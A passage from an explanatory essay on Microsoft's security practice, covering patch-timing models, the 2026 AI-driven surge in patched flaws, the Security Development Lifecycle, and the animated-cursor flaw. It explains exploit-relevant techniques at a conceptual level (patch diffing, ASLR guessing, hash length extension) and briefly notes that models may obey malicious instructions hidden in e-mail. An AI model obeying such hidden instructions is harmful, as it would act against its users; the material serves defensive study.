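The model treats the cost of a round as fixed and leaves out the cost of testing each patch, but this matters little because the testing cost per patch is the same whatever the interval. A more serious omission is that the model doesn't account for how greatly flaws differ in the harm they do. By November 10, 2026, software from all vendors had received some 95,000 CVE numbers (the public identifiers for single vulnerabilities) that year. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added only 217 entries to its list of flaws under attack, as Chris Goettl of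 the software firm Ivanti pointed out in Krebs (2026), *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. If nobody would have attacked most of the additional flaws, *r* rises tenfold but the average *h* falls, so the best interval changes much less.

The model also assumes that patches work and that a flaw is equally dangerous before and after its patch comes out. Neither is true.

### Two published models

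Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, dealt with faulty patches. Their model covers one administrator who must decide when to install one patch. The chance that the patch will turn out to be bad, *p*fail, falls over time as other people try it and report problems. The chance of a break-in, *p*breach, rises as attack tools spread. The administrator should install the patch as soon as

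*p*fail × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing) ≤ *p*breach × (cost of recovering from a break-in)

To estimate *p*fail, the probability that a patch is bad, Shostack and his co-authors went through the CVE database and recorded how often vendors had withdrawn or replaced a patch. In *Microsoft and Security*, a post to the Bugtraq mailing list, Shostack wrote that about one patch in six "gets replaced at some point", mostly within about 30 days. If installing costs almost nothing and a break-in costs twice as much to clean up as a bad patch, an administrator should install on the first day only if the chance of a break-in is at least one in twelve. The true threshold is probably lower, since a vendor may replace a patch that did most customers no harm.

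The advice to wait for others to try a patch also works only if some companies ignore it, since otherwise nobody would discover the bad patches.

*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models the whole patch schedule, rather than a single patch, as a game in which a vendor chooses how often to release patches and a customer chooses how often to install them. Total losses are lowest when the two cycles match, as they do when a company updates every Patch Tuesday. But each side considers only its own costs, so the customer may well choose a different cycle. The cycles can match if the vendor bears part of the customer's patching costs. Making the vendor liable for damage does not achieve this by itself.

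That result complicates Schneier's argument that liability would improve software security, though the model concerns patching and not how many flaws a vendor ships. It supports what Microsoft did in 2003, because smaller patches, fewer installers and fewer restarts moved part of the cost of patching from the customer to the vendor.

### Patches as blueprints

The main objection to a big monthly release is that every patch shows attackers where a flaw was. An attacker compares the old program with the new one to find what changed. If the new version checks the length of an input and the old one does not, an overlong input will probably cause an overflow on any machine without the patch. Ballmer acknowledged this in 2003 and added that very few attacks came before a patch.

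Researchers had automated part of the work of turning a patch into an exploit by 2008. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs. Their tools looked for checks that a patch had added and calculated an input that would fail one of them. Within minutes, the tools produced inputs that triggered the flaw in all five programs. The researchers warned that because Windows Update delivered patches gradually, an attacker who received one early could attack people still waiting for it.

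If releasing a patch creates much of the danger, holding a finished patch until Patch Tuesday adds less risk than it seems to. Suppose a flaw is ten times as dangerous once its patch is public. A finished patch waits 15 days on average under a monthly schedule, so the wait lowers the total risk if the fixed date leads customers to install the patch more than a day and a half sooner. This reasoning fails for a zero-day, which attackers already know about, so the schedule has an exception for emergencies.

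Language models have made patches easier to exploit. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, agreed with Microsoft that customers now need to install patches "immediately". The clearest evidence concerns Microsoft's exploitability index, which rates how likely attackers are to find a reliable way to exploit each flaw. Administrators use it to decide which patches can wait. Anthropic's security researchers gave its Mythos Preview model 14 known vulnerabilities that Microsoft had rated "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited, and it produced working demonstrations for 13 of them. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable concluded that the index is "centered around humans, not AI tools" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2026). The index is also unreliable for human attackers. In July 2026 Microsoft initially rated a SharePoint flaw "less likely" to be exploited, although CISA had put it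 on its list of exploited vulnerabilities on July 1.

A laboratory demonstration is still some way from an attack on a real company, and 14 flaws are a small sample. The index's prediction that no attacker would bother with most of them may have been right. But attackers skipped many flaws because writing an exploit took a skilled person's time, and the models have reduced the time needed.

In the worm years, the delay between patch and attack fell from 331 days for Nimda to 17 for Sasser. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) examined Microsoft's data up to November 30 and found 4.7 times as many flaws as in 2025, but only 21 that Microsoft had marked as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. Microsoft usually sets that mark when it releases the patch, so the count probably misses most attacks that begin afterward. In *The November 2026 Security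 Update Review*, Dustin Childs (2026) of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, attributed the scarcity of zero-days to AI being better at "reversing patches" than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. On that view, attackers have shifted to the days after Patch Tuesday.

### The surge of 2026

In 2025 Microsoft fixed about 100 vulnerabilities a month. By the fall of 2026 it was fixing ten times as many.

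| Release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | about 100 |
| June 2026 | about 200 |
| July 2026 | 570 |
| August 2026 | about 400 |
| September 2026 | 974 |
| October 2026 | over 1,400 |
| November 2026 | nearly 1,100 |

Microsoft fixed more vulnerabilities in its October release than in all of 2025, when it fixed just over 1,100, according to *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026).

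Other sources give different totals for November. Microsoft's formal list has 1,094 entries, including 726 for Windows and 174 for Office, as Otto (2026) reported in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*. Krebs counted 1,093. Cisco's researchers counted 1,095, according to gHale (2026) in *November's Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*, while Nair (2026) gave 1,235 in *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability*. The totals differ partly because Microsoft's Edge browser uses Google's Chromium code. Some trackers include Google's Chromium fixes, and Krebs generally leaves them out.

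The August counts are the most confusing. Schneier quoted a press report of some 620 fixes, while other reports gave roughly 400. The larger number may belong to July, for which a count of 622 also circulated, and Muncaster named July and September, but not August, as record months. Headline claims also depend on the choice of tracker. Childs wrote that November, like October, had exceeded every previous year, but it fell just short of Muncaster's figure for 2025.

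A Windows machine gets all of its fixes in one cumulative package, so customers do not have to install a thousand fixes separately. The extra work is deciding which machines to update first and testing a package that changes far more code. In October 2026 Microsoft began sorting the flaws into "risk cohorts" to help customers with this work. Zero Day Initiative welcomed the cohorts in *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) as a return of the old security bulletins, which had also grouped several flaws together.

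Worms need flaws that let an anonymous attacker run code over a network without any action by the user, and Code Red, Slammer and Blaster each used only one. Childs counted 59 new flaws of this kind in October and 30 in November.

### How Microsoft finds so many

Microsoft attributes the surge to AI, and in particular to a system called MDASH, the "multi-model agentic scanning harness". Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) described how it works on Windows:

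1. AI models, some of them from other companies, scan the most critical Windows programs for possible vulnerabilities.
2. Models from several families debate each candidate, and the system discards those that do not hold up.
3. A second system, built for Windows, tries to prove that the remaining candidates are real.
4. Engineers receive only the findings with the highest confidence. AI tools suggest fixes, search for similar flaws elsewhere in the code and choose which tests to run. People review the changes.

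The third step matters because false alarms could easily take up more of the engineers' time than real flaws. Microsoft did not publish an error rate or the share of each month's flaws that MDASH had found. In July it warned customers that updates would grow, and called the higher volume evidence that defenders were getting better. The rise is far too steep to come from a single year's programming mistakes, so most of the flaws were probably older. That raises a separate question about the quality of Microsoft's earlier work.

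Schneier saw the surge as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicted that the counts would keep rising as the models improved and then fall as the flaws ran out. November's total was lower than October's, but one month is too little to show that the decline has begun.

Anderson's thought experiment from 2001 suggests that the transition could be dangerous. In it, the defender finds one percent of a product's million bugs in a year, and a lone attacker finds about one that the defender missed. If AI makes both 100 times as fast, the defender finds 63 percent, but the attacker finds about 37 bugs that remain unfixed. The defender clearly wins only at around 1,000 times the original speed, when about 45 bugs remain and the attacker will almost certainly miss them all. The real numbers are unknown, and Microsoft has the advantage of its own source code and early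 access to strong models. The example also assumes that customers install every patch before the attacker strikes.

### The price of speed

Larger and faster releases also break more things. After the September 2026 release, some companies' remote desktop connections failed after a few minutes, and some servers hung when people tried to sign in. Other customers lost access to shared folders on virtual machines or lost sound from USB audio devices. Microsoft acknowledged the problems three days after the release and published a fix three days later. It was the sixth emergency patch for failures caused by the September release, according to *Microsoft Releases Emergency Patch to Fix RDS Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026). Haste can also leave flaws open. The emergency .NET update in October included second fixes for two vulnerabilities that Patch Tuesday had not fully fixed.

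The work is also hard on the people who do it. In a British survey that Muncaster cited in October, 22 percent of security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked time off to avoid Patch Tuesday.

Customers therefore get conflicting advice. In July Krebs on Security suggested that home users might wait a few days before installing 570 fixes, because a release of that size was more likely to make systems unstable. By September Schneier was telling people not to wait at all. In Beattie and colleagues' terms, AI has raised both *p*fail and *p*breach, and how long to wait depends on the machine. A server open to the internet should probably get its patches at once. An office PC behind a firewall can wait a little longer while the company tests the update on a few machines. Microsoft can also reverse a single faulty change remotely, so customers don't have to uninstall the whole update and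 lose its other protections.

Other vendors have shortened their schedules. In July 2026 Adobe, which had followed Microsoft's monthly cycle, began releasing updates twice a month, on the second and fourth Tuesdays, and cited AI as a reason. Goettl said Oracle, Cisco and Mozilla were also releasing updates more often. Google published a Chrome update with 213 fixes on November 3 and another with nine the following week. Browsers can be updated this often partly because they update themselves and restart in seconds, whereas a company may have to schedule a database server's restart weeks ahead.

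Microsoft is trying to reduce that cost with hotpatching, which installs many security fixes without a restart. In the illustration above, cutting the cost of a round to a tenth would shorten the best interval from 9.5 days to three. Microsoft has urged customers to move toward continuous, risk-based patching, but it still releases its own updates on a monthly schedule. The next release is due on December 8, 2026.

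## The Security Development Lifecycle, mandatory from 2004

Monthly updates fixed software that customers already had. To ship software with fewer flaws, Microsoft turned the one-time security pushes of 2002 into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

Lipner and his colleagues presented the plan to Microsoft's senior leaders in 2004. Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the meeting was shorter than scheduled. Ballmer told the room, "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The SDL took effect on July 1. The Secure Windows Initiative, which until 2002 could only advise product teams, now had the power to hold up a release.

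The SDL applied to any program that Microsoft expected to handle personal or sensitive information, to run in a company or other organization, or to connect to a network. Few products were exempt. Lipner and Howard's 2005 paper on the SDL gave *The Magic School Bus*, a series of games for very young children, as an example of one that was. Even an exempt game was not allowed to interfere with the security of the system it ran on.

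### Four principles

Microsoft based the SDL on four principles, which it abbreviated as SD3+C:

- **Secure by design:** developers plan and write the software so that it protects itself and its data and resists attack.
- **Secure by default:** because some flaws will remain, the software arrives with few rights and with rarely used features off. Windows Server 2003 had already done this with its web server.
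- **Secure in deployment:** customers get tools and instructions for running the software safely, and updates that are easy to install.
- **Communications:** the vendor prepares for the discovery of flaws and tells customers openly how to protect themselves.

Lipner and Howard expected the most benefit from secure by design, which reduces the number of flaws, and secure by default, which limits the harm from those that remain.

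### The phases

The table combines Lipner and Howard's description with Microsoft's public guide to version 5.2 of the SDL, from 2012.

| Phase | What the team does | What it produces | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers take a security course every year | Attendance figures | Senior managers, who see the figures |
| Requirements | Registers the project and decides which parts need the closest review | A risk assessment and severity thresholds for bugs | The security advisor, who must approve the thresholds |
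| Design | Plans the architecture, documents the attack surface and models threats | Threat models and any extra conditions for release | The advisor, who checks the threat models |
| Implementation | Writes code to a standard, scans it and reviews it | Code without banned functions; scan results | The advisor, who can ask for more scans |
| Verification | Holds a security push and attacks the nearly finished product | Test results and fixes | Outside testers, whose findings the team must resolve |
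| Release | Undergoes the Final Security Review | A response plan and a signed approval | The advisor, or executives if the team appeals |
| Response | Investigates reported flaws and traces their causes | Updates, and changes to tools or training | The response center, which manages each case |

The security advisor, whom Microsoft's staff called the "security buddy", came from the central security team and stayed with a project from start to release. One of the advisor's first jobs was to agree with the product team on a "bug bar", which defined how severe each kind of vulnerability was and which ones the team had to fix before release. According to Microsoft's *Phase 1*, the team could make the bar stricter but never relax it, even as the release date approached. Without such a rule, a team that was running late could decide that its remaining bugs were minor.

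Lipner and Howard called the security push in the verification phase a "historical accident", because Windows Server 2003 was nearly finished when the 2002 push started. Microsoft kept the push because it let teams search old code that nobody had touched during the project.

### Rules and tools for writing code

**Banned functions** are standard commands that programmers have often misused. One was strcpy, the C function that does the kind of unchecked copying in Aleph One's example. For Windows Vista, Microsoft replaced more than 140,000 calls to such functions with calls to safer ones, most of which require the programmer to state the destination's size.

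Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Microsoft's two oldest, PREfix and PREfast, looked for errors such as buffer overflows and variables that a program used before giving them a value. They could scan far more code than people could read, but they produced many false alarms.

**Code annotations** give these tools information that C leaves out. A function that fills a buffer may receive the buffer's address and a number, but nothing in the language connects the two. A programmer can use Microsoft's Standard Annotation Language (SAL) to record that the number is the buffer's length. A tool can then warn about a call that supplies a 16-byte buffer and a length of 32.

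**Fuzzing** means feeding a program large numbers of damaged files or messages and watching for crashes. A tester usually starts with valid files, called templates, and changes parts of them at random. Fuzzing can find errors that static analysis misses, but testers must set it up separately for each file format and network protocol. Threat models help them decide which to fuzz first.

Compiler and system defenses make remaining flaws harder to exploit. Vista kept the /GS check and added address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads code at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who controls the return address doesn't know where to point it.

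### The Final Security Review

In the Final Security Review, reviewers assess whether the software is secure enough to give to customers. Microsoft introduced the review in late 2002 and early 2003 for Windows Server 2003, and it significantly affected that product's default settings.

The central security team checks that the threat models are complete, that the product team has run all the required tools, and that the bugs it postponed or dismissed were below the bar for fixing. For a major product, testers also try to break in. Lipner and Howard did not expect these attacks to find many flaws. If they did, the earlier phases had gone wrong, and the product team had to go back and fix the cause, not only the flaws the testers found.

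A team that can't meet a requirement may ask the advisor for an exception, preferably long before the review. The review has three possible outcomes, according to Microsoft's *Phase 5*:

1. The team has fixed every problem, and the advisor certifies the product.
2. The advisor certifies the product with exceptions, which the team must record and correct in the next release.
3. The advisor and the team can't agree, and the product can't ship. The team must meet the requirements or appeal to the executive in charge of its business and the executive responsible for security.

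A team that falsely claims to be exempt from the SDL, or ships without approval, fails automatically, and the case goes to the same executives.

Some passages of the guide allow no product to pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity, while others allow a product to pass with exceptions for unresolved security issues. Management made the final decision, so an advisor could stop a release only if executives agreed. This was still a large change from 2001, when the security staff could only try to persuade product groups. Under the SDL, a team that wanted to ship with a known problem had to give a senior manager its reasons in writing.

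The review also became shorter. In 2005 it started two to six months before the software was complete. The 2012 guide recommended starting four to six weeks before release and allowed a few days to six weeks for the work.

### A flaw that got through: the animated cursor

Vista was the first new version of Windows after the SDL became mandatory. On December 20, 2006, after Vista's release to businesses but before its release to consumers, Alex Sotirov of the security firm Determina reported a vulnerability in the way Windows loaded animated cursors, such as the spinning ring shown while a user waits. An attacker could use a web page or e-mail to deliver a malicious cursor file and take control of the computer.

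A cursor file consists of labeled records, each of which includes its own length. The record labeled "anih" should hold 36 bytes of settings. Windows used the record's stated length when copying it into a 36-byte space, so a 100-byte record would overwrite the 64 bytes beyond that space. Microsoft tried to fix this in 2005. But as Godefroid explained in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (2008), the fix checked the length of only the first anih record, while Windows loaded all of them. An attacker could therefore put a valid record first and an oversized one second.

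Howard published an unusually frank analysis on Microsoft's new SDL blog in April 2007. The table draws on reports of it in Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*, Vaas's *Microsoft to Fix Development with Lessons Learned from ANI* (2007), and ESJ's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable to Animated Cursors* (2007).

| Safeguard | Why it failed | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
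| Review | The code came from Windows 2000, before the SDL, and reviewers missed the flaw | Howard later advised teams to review their oldest code first |
| Banned functions | The list did not include memcpy, the copying function involved | Microsoft considered a ban for new code |
| Static analysis | The tools gave such calls only a very low-priority warning, because most were harmless | None; Howard called this an unsolved research problem |
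| Annotations | The buffer's length was inside another data structure, where SAL could not connect it to the buffer | None reported |
| Fuzzing | No template had a second anih record | The fuzzers began duplicating parts of files |
| /GS check | The compiler saw no buffer of the kind it protected, so it added no check | A new setting made the compiler protect more functions |
| ASLR | The program caught its own crashes, so an attacker could guess again | Microsoft promised closer attention to code that hides crashes |

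Microsoft banned memcpy from new code in 2009. Its replacement, memcpy_s, requires the programmer to specify the size of the destination, but specifying the wrong size can still cause an overflow.

The ASLR failure shows how a feature meant for reliability can weaken a defense. Suppose that when Windows starts, it loads a piece of code at one of 256 possible addresses. An attacker who gets only one guess has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the code. If wrong guesses do no visible damage, the attacker can try every address and will succeed after about 128 tries on average.

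Fuzzing failed even though Microsoft had fuzzed this code extensively, as the SDL required. More runs with the same templates would hardly have helped, because a random fuzzer can turn another record into an anih record only by changing its four-letter label to exactly the right letters. Even if it changed only those four bytes, it would succeed once in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which would take about 500 days at 100 tests a second.

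Godefroid and other Microsoft researchers had built a fuzzer called SAGE that avoids this problem. It runs the program on a valid file and records every decision that depends on the file's contents, such as whether a label reads "anih". It then calculates which bytes would reverse one of those decisions and tests a file containing them. Starting from a cursor file with one anih record, SAGE produced a file that triggered the flaw after 7,706 tests and 7 hours 36 minutes on a single processor core. The researchers already knew where the flaw was, which made the test easier in one respect. Better evidence came later, when SAGE found roughly a third of the security bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7, according to *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser* (Christakis and Godefroid, 2015).

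### The cursor flaw in the response phase

The response phase also took a long time, with 104 days between Sotirov's report and the patch's release on April 3, 2007. Reavey (2007) explained in *An inside look into building and releasing MS07-017* that the fix depended on changes to another part of Windows and that Microsoft chose to repair seven reported vulnerabilities together. Testing involved hundreds of people and at one point found more than 80 potential problems. Microsoft had planned to release the patch on April 10, but attacks began in late March, so it cut the last tests short. The incomplete patch of 2005 is a good reason to investigate a flaw thoroughly, but customers were exposed while Microsoft did so.

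Howard reported that the attacks then in circulation failed on Vista because Internet Explorer ran with few rights, but he acknowledged that an attacker could write one that got around this restriction.

Stone (2007) argued in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017* that a security update does not mean the SDL has failed, because the SDL includes a plan for responding to flaws. That is fair for any single flaw, but if every failure counts as part of the process, only the number and severity of flaws over time can show whether it works.

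Jonathan Bitle of the security firm Qualys predicted that old code would be the "Achilles' heel of SDL". The history of the cursor code supports his prediction. Before Christakis and Godefroid could prove that it contained no more exploitable buffer overflows, they had to fix several that they found. The proof took three months for a few thousand lines and rested on assumptions, including limits on how often certain loops could repeat. At that pace, nobody could have done the same for all of Windows. Howard wrote later in 2007 that the age of a piece of code was a better predictor of how many vulnerabilities it contained than its length, its complexity or how often it changed.

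### A small team of advisors

The central security team was small by design. At first, two or three people in the Secure Windows Initiative were supposed to review all of Windows for security bugs, which Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine was "a completely naive approach". Product teams also knew their own code and controlled their own schedules, so they were best placed to fix the code. Advisors were there to help the teams solve their problems themselves.

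An advisor who must judge a product after working with its team for a year or more may find it hard to tell colleagues that they can't ship. Microsoft reduced this risk by keeping advisors outside the product groups and by sending disputes to both an executive responsible for security and the one who wanted the product released. Automated tools also helped, since an advisor cannot easily overlook a failed scan out of politeness. By 2010, the SDL required separate tools for finding flaws, tracking a team's compliance and helping advisors, according to Lipner (2010).

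### Cost, delay and box-ticking

The SDL was expensive. By 2012 Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles. If each spent half a day a year in training, as Lipner and Howard described, training alone took 15,000 working days a year, or about 65 years of one person's work. Lipner and Howard asserted that fewer patches and happier customers outweighed the expense, but they published no accounts to prove it. Lipner advised his successor to insist that every requirement work, because telling all the developers to do something takes a lot of effort. Howard's team would not consider a new requirement unless the proposal included a way to automate it.

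Some of the delay was deliberate, since the Final Security Review was meant to check whether a product was ready. Lipner recommended starting early. In an article for SAFECode, an industry group for secure software, he wrote that "the security is done when the product is done", so a team that did the work as it went along should face few surprises at the end. He also warned against treating the SDL as a checklist. The cursor flaw illustrates that danger, because the team had carried out the required fuzzing and still missed it. It is easy to verify that a team has fuzzed a file format, but fuzzing it with the right templates takes judgment.

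Small companies also could not copy a program built for Microsoft's resources. Microsoft (2010) published a simplified version. Securosis' *Comments on Microsoft Simplified SDL* judged that a company performing each step "even half-assed" would have much more secure applications, but expected most developers to resist adopting all of it.

### The version for agile teams

The original phases suited products that took years to build. Agile teams work in "sprints" of a few weeks and may release something at the end of each one. They cannot hold a security push and a six-week review every time. Developers complained, and Microsoft created SDL-Agile, which sorts the requirements by how often a team must meet them:

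- **Every-sprint requirements** are essential to any release, such as running the analysis tools and modeling threats to new features.
- **Bucket requirements** need regular attention but not in every sprint. The team picks at least one task from each of three groups per sprint, so that it gets through all of them over time. Microsoft's *Appendix Q* includes updating the bug bar among these tasks.
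- **One-time requirements**, such as naming the people responsible for security, apply mainly at the start of a project.

This spreads the work out, but a team can then release software while some bucket tasks are overdue to be repeated. The risk is acceptable more often for an online service than for a boxed product, because the company can fix its own servers within hours. Lipner recalled that Microsoft also let teams meet some requirements after release.

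At about the same time, Microsoft began revising the SDL's requirements less often. It switched from every six months to once a year in October 2007, which left more time to build tools and try them out.

### The continuous SDL

Microsoft's current list has ten practices. Several are familiar, including threat modeling, security testing, training and response. Others address risks that mattered less when Microsoft sold software on discs: the security of code from outside suppliers, the systems engineers use to build software, and the cloud platforms where it runs. The first practice, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, keeps the bug bar as a minimum level of quality for which engineering teams are accountable.

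In March 2024, Microsoft announced what it called the continuous SDL (Microsoft, 2024). A cloud service may change many times a day, so a single review before release soon goes out of date. Microsoft instead collects evidence from the systems engineers use to build, test and release code, so it can see when a service stops meeting a requirement.

People still make some of the decisions. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes central tools that create a task for each requirement an online service must meet. A security manager and a privacy manager each verify that the team has completed the tasks. Their checks include whether the team has resolved any exceptions and connected the service to Microsoft's monitoring.

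### AI in the SDL

The tools for online services also track which AI models need security and privacy reviews. Models are harder to check than ordinary code. A reviewer can inspect a program and establish that it tests the length of every record, but can't establish by inspection that a model will ignore malicious instructions hidden in an e-mail. A team can test the model on thousands of such e-mails, but, as with the cursor templates, the tests can miss kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

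In July 2026 Microsoft announced an update to the SDL to account for attacks that use AI. It listed no new tasks but changed when the work happens. Teams are to use AI to look for vulnerabilities while they build and review a feature, before they release it. Most of the thousands of flaws that Microsoft patched that year were in products already in use, where each fix requires an update. Finding those flaws during development would spare customers from having to install the updates. Human experts still evaluate the findings and decide which risks to accept.

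Microsoft also applies the SDL to code that engineers write with AI, as Tony Rice of its security office explained in Microsoft's advice for security chiefs. This matters because AI can introduce vulnerabilities as well as find them. Howard, now a member of Microsoft's Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, discussed both effects in his NDC Security 2026 keynote, *25 Years of the Microsoft SDL*. (The title counts from the early days of the Secure Windows Initiative.)

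According to daily.dev's summary of the keynote, Howard reported that AI agents had cut the time needed to resolve security problems by 73 percent, from 5.9 months to 1.6 months. If the figures cover similar problems, that is a major improvement in the slowest part of the process. However, the comparison does not isolate the agents' effect, because the average would also fall if a team gave them its easiest fixes first. Even 1.6 months is far longer than attackers now need to exploit some flaws once they know about them.

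Howard also warned that language models can write code with subtle weaknesses, such as vulnerability to the hash length extension attack. A program may try to protect a message by combining it with a secret and calculating a short fingerprint, or hash, of the two. With several common hash functions, an attacker who knows the fingerprint and the length of the secret can add text to the message and calculate a valid new fingerprint without knowing the secret. The code works correctly in every ordinary test, so Howard wanted people to keep reviewing what the models produce. For memory-safety flaws like the one in the cursor code, he urged developers to move from C and C++ to languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors automatically.

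## Whether the lifecycle reduced vulnerabilities: the evidence since 2003

People who say that the SDL worked may mean that Microsoft's programmers wrote fewer new flaws, that attackers found the remaining flaws harder to exploit, or that few flaws were left. One claim can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence. Microsoft's early figures were counts of security bulletins, which are mainly evidence about the number of new flaws and are hard to interpret even for that purpose.

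### Before and after the security pushes

Gates gave the first comparisons in a 2004 e-mail to customers, and Howard repeated them in *Security Progress at Microsoft*, a post on a company blog. The Windows figures cover only bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important.

| Product | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Period compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market | 78% |
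| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months each | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 months each | 86% |

Howard added that IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, had gone almost a year without needing a security bulletin. Lipner and Howard reported that after two years it had needed one, for a component that was off by default. This is a remarkable record for the successor to the program that spread Code Red, since attackers had good reason to look for flaws in it.

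Critics objected to the Windows comparison because Microsoft had added the "important" rating only after Windows 2000 came out. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replied that the company had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That was the right correction, but it relied on Microsoft's ratings of its own products.

Later counts showed a smaller but still large gap between the two versions of Windows. In March 2005 eWeek reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, or 61 percent fewer. Howard told Microsoft's press office that November that Server 2003 had had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. These figures are hard to reconcile with those of 2004. To reach 24, Server 2003 would have needed 15 more bulletins in the 45 days between day 320 and its first anniversary, so the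 later counts probably used a different period or method.

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, but they concluded in the same paper that the SDL was effective. By the end of the year, Howard was no longer cautious. Microsoft's *How Do They Do It?*, which he wrote for outside developers, answered whether the SDL works with "a resounding Yes!" and put the reduction in security defects at 50 to 60 percent.

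None of the products in the table had gone through the whole SDL. The first products to do so, including SQL Server 2005, came out in November 2005. The early figures are therefore mostly evidence about the security pushes of 2002. Microsoft also held those pushes after an unusually bad period, and a bad period is often followed by a better one regardless of what anyone does. This problem matters most for SQL Server and Exchange, where the comparison is between two periods in the life of the same product.

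### Vista and XP

Windows Vista was a harder test of the SDL. Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, compared Vista's first year with XP's. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1*, Visual Studio Magazine's *Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6-Month Mark* and Computerworld.

| Measure | Vista | XP |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities fixed in the first six months | 12 | 36 |
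| Vulnerabilities fixed in the first year | 36 | 65 |
| Security bulletins in the first year | 17 | 30 |
| Separate days with a patch | 9 | 26 |
| Known flaws still unpatched after a year | 30 | 54 |

Much of the fall from 26 patch days to nine came from the monthly schedule, which did not exist in XP's first year. The number of vulnerabilities fixed is a better measure, but Vista's lead over XP on that measure shrank quickly. Microsoft fixed 24 flaws in Vista's second six months, compared with 29 in XP's.

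Cherry, the independent analyst, called the six-month count "meaningless" and doubted that enough people were looking at Vista yet, but he said Microsoft was "absolutely" doing a better job with security. Pescatore, the Gartner analyst who had advised companies to drop IIS, thought Vista a major improvement on XP. But he considered it more important to know which flaws attackers were targeting and how much trouble the patches caused. Andrew Storms of the security firm nCircle accepted the comparison with XP but said there were too many variables to compare Vista with other systems, as Jones had done. Jones counted 36 fixes for Vista, 116 for Apple's Mac OS X and 360 for a reduced version of Red Hat's Linux.

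### What a count can miss

The SDL is meant to reduce the number of flaws in a product, but published vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws and how the vendor reports them.

A fall in reported vulnerabilities can also reflect less searching. In 2005 Lipner told eWeek that the SDL "has driven security researchers to look elsewhere". If they left because flaws in Windows had become hard to find, that is a success, but their departure would then have reduced the number of reported vulnerabilities even if the code had stopped improving. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for the Tomcat web server. In both projects, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

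**Bundling.** One entry in a vulnerability count can cover several flaws. Mike Shaver of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, complained in eWeek's *Microsoft Report on IE Security Draws Mozilla Rebuttal* that Microsoft sometimes counted several repaired defects, say seven, as one vulnerability. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research center, made a similar point about monthly patches in *What security push?* (2007), but agreed that the quality of Microsoft's code had "definitely improved".

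**Silent fixes.** Microsoft's public counts covered flaws that outsiders reported and Microsoft fixed in security updates. When its own staff or contractors found a flaw, it often put the fix in a service pack without announcing it. Mozilla's *Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Metrics* (2007) granted that service packs get more thorough testing but objected that customers sometimes waited a year or more for the fix. Mozilla published the flaws it found itself, so its totals looked worse. Silent fixes also complicate comparisons over time. A company that gets better at finding its own flaws will publish fewer. This reflects safer software, but outsiders can't tell whether the count fell for that reason or because fewer people outside the company were looking for flaws.

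Both the number of flaws and their severity ratings depend on the tracker. Jones counted 66 known flaws in Vista after one year. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams report in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* that the US government's National Vulnerability Database also listed 66 in April 2009, after 29 months. Microsoft rated five of Vista's first 12 flaws critical, while the database rated ten of them high.

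**Code size.** A larger program has more places for mistakes, so a raw count of vulnerabilities understates the improvement in a system that has grown. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code, and Windows 2000 had about 35 million. But dividing by the number of lines would not reliably correct for this, because Zimmermann and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between the size of Vista's program files and their vulnerabilities.

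Attackers prefer software that many people run. A critic in SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* knew of no business or government body that used Vista and argued that malware writers therefore had no reason to attack it.

A hypothetical example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose each researcher has a 0.1 percent chance per year of finding any particular flaw in a product. The new version in the middle column has as many flaws as the old one, but it attracts fewer researchers, and the vendor lists two flaws in each published entry.

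| | Old version | New version, equally flawed | New version, half the flaws, far more searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws at release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Researchers | 60 | 40 | 600 |
| Flaws found in a year | 58 | 39 | 226 |
| Published entries | 58 | 20 | 113 |
| Flaws left | 942 | 961 | 274 |

In the middle column, the published count falls by two-thirds, but customers end the year with slightly more unfixed flaws than before. In the last column, the product is twice as good, but its published count nearly doubles.

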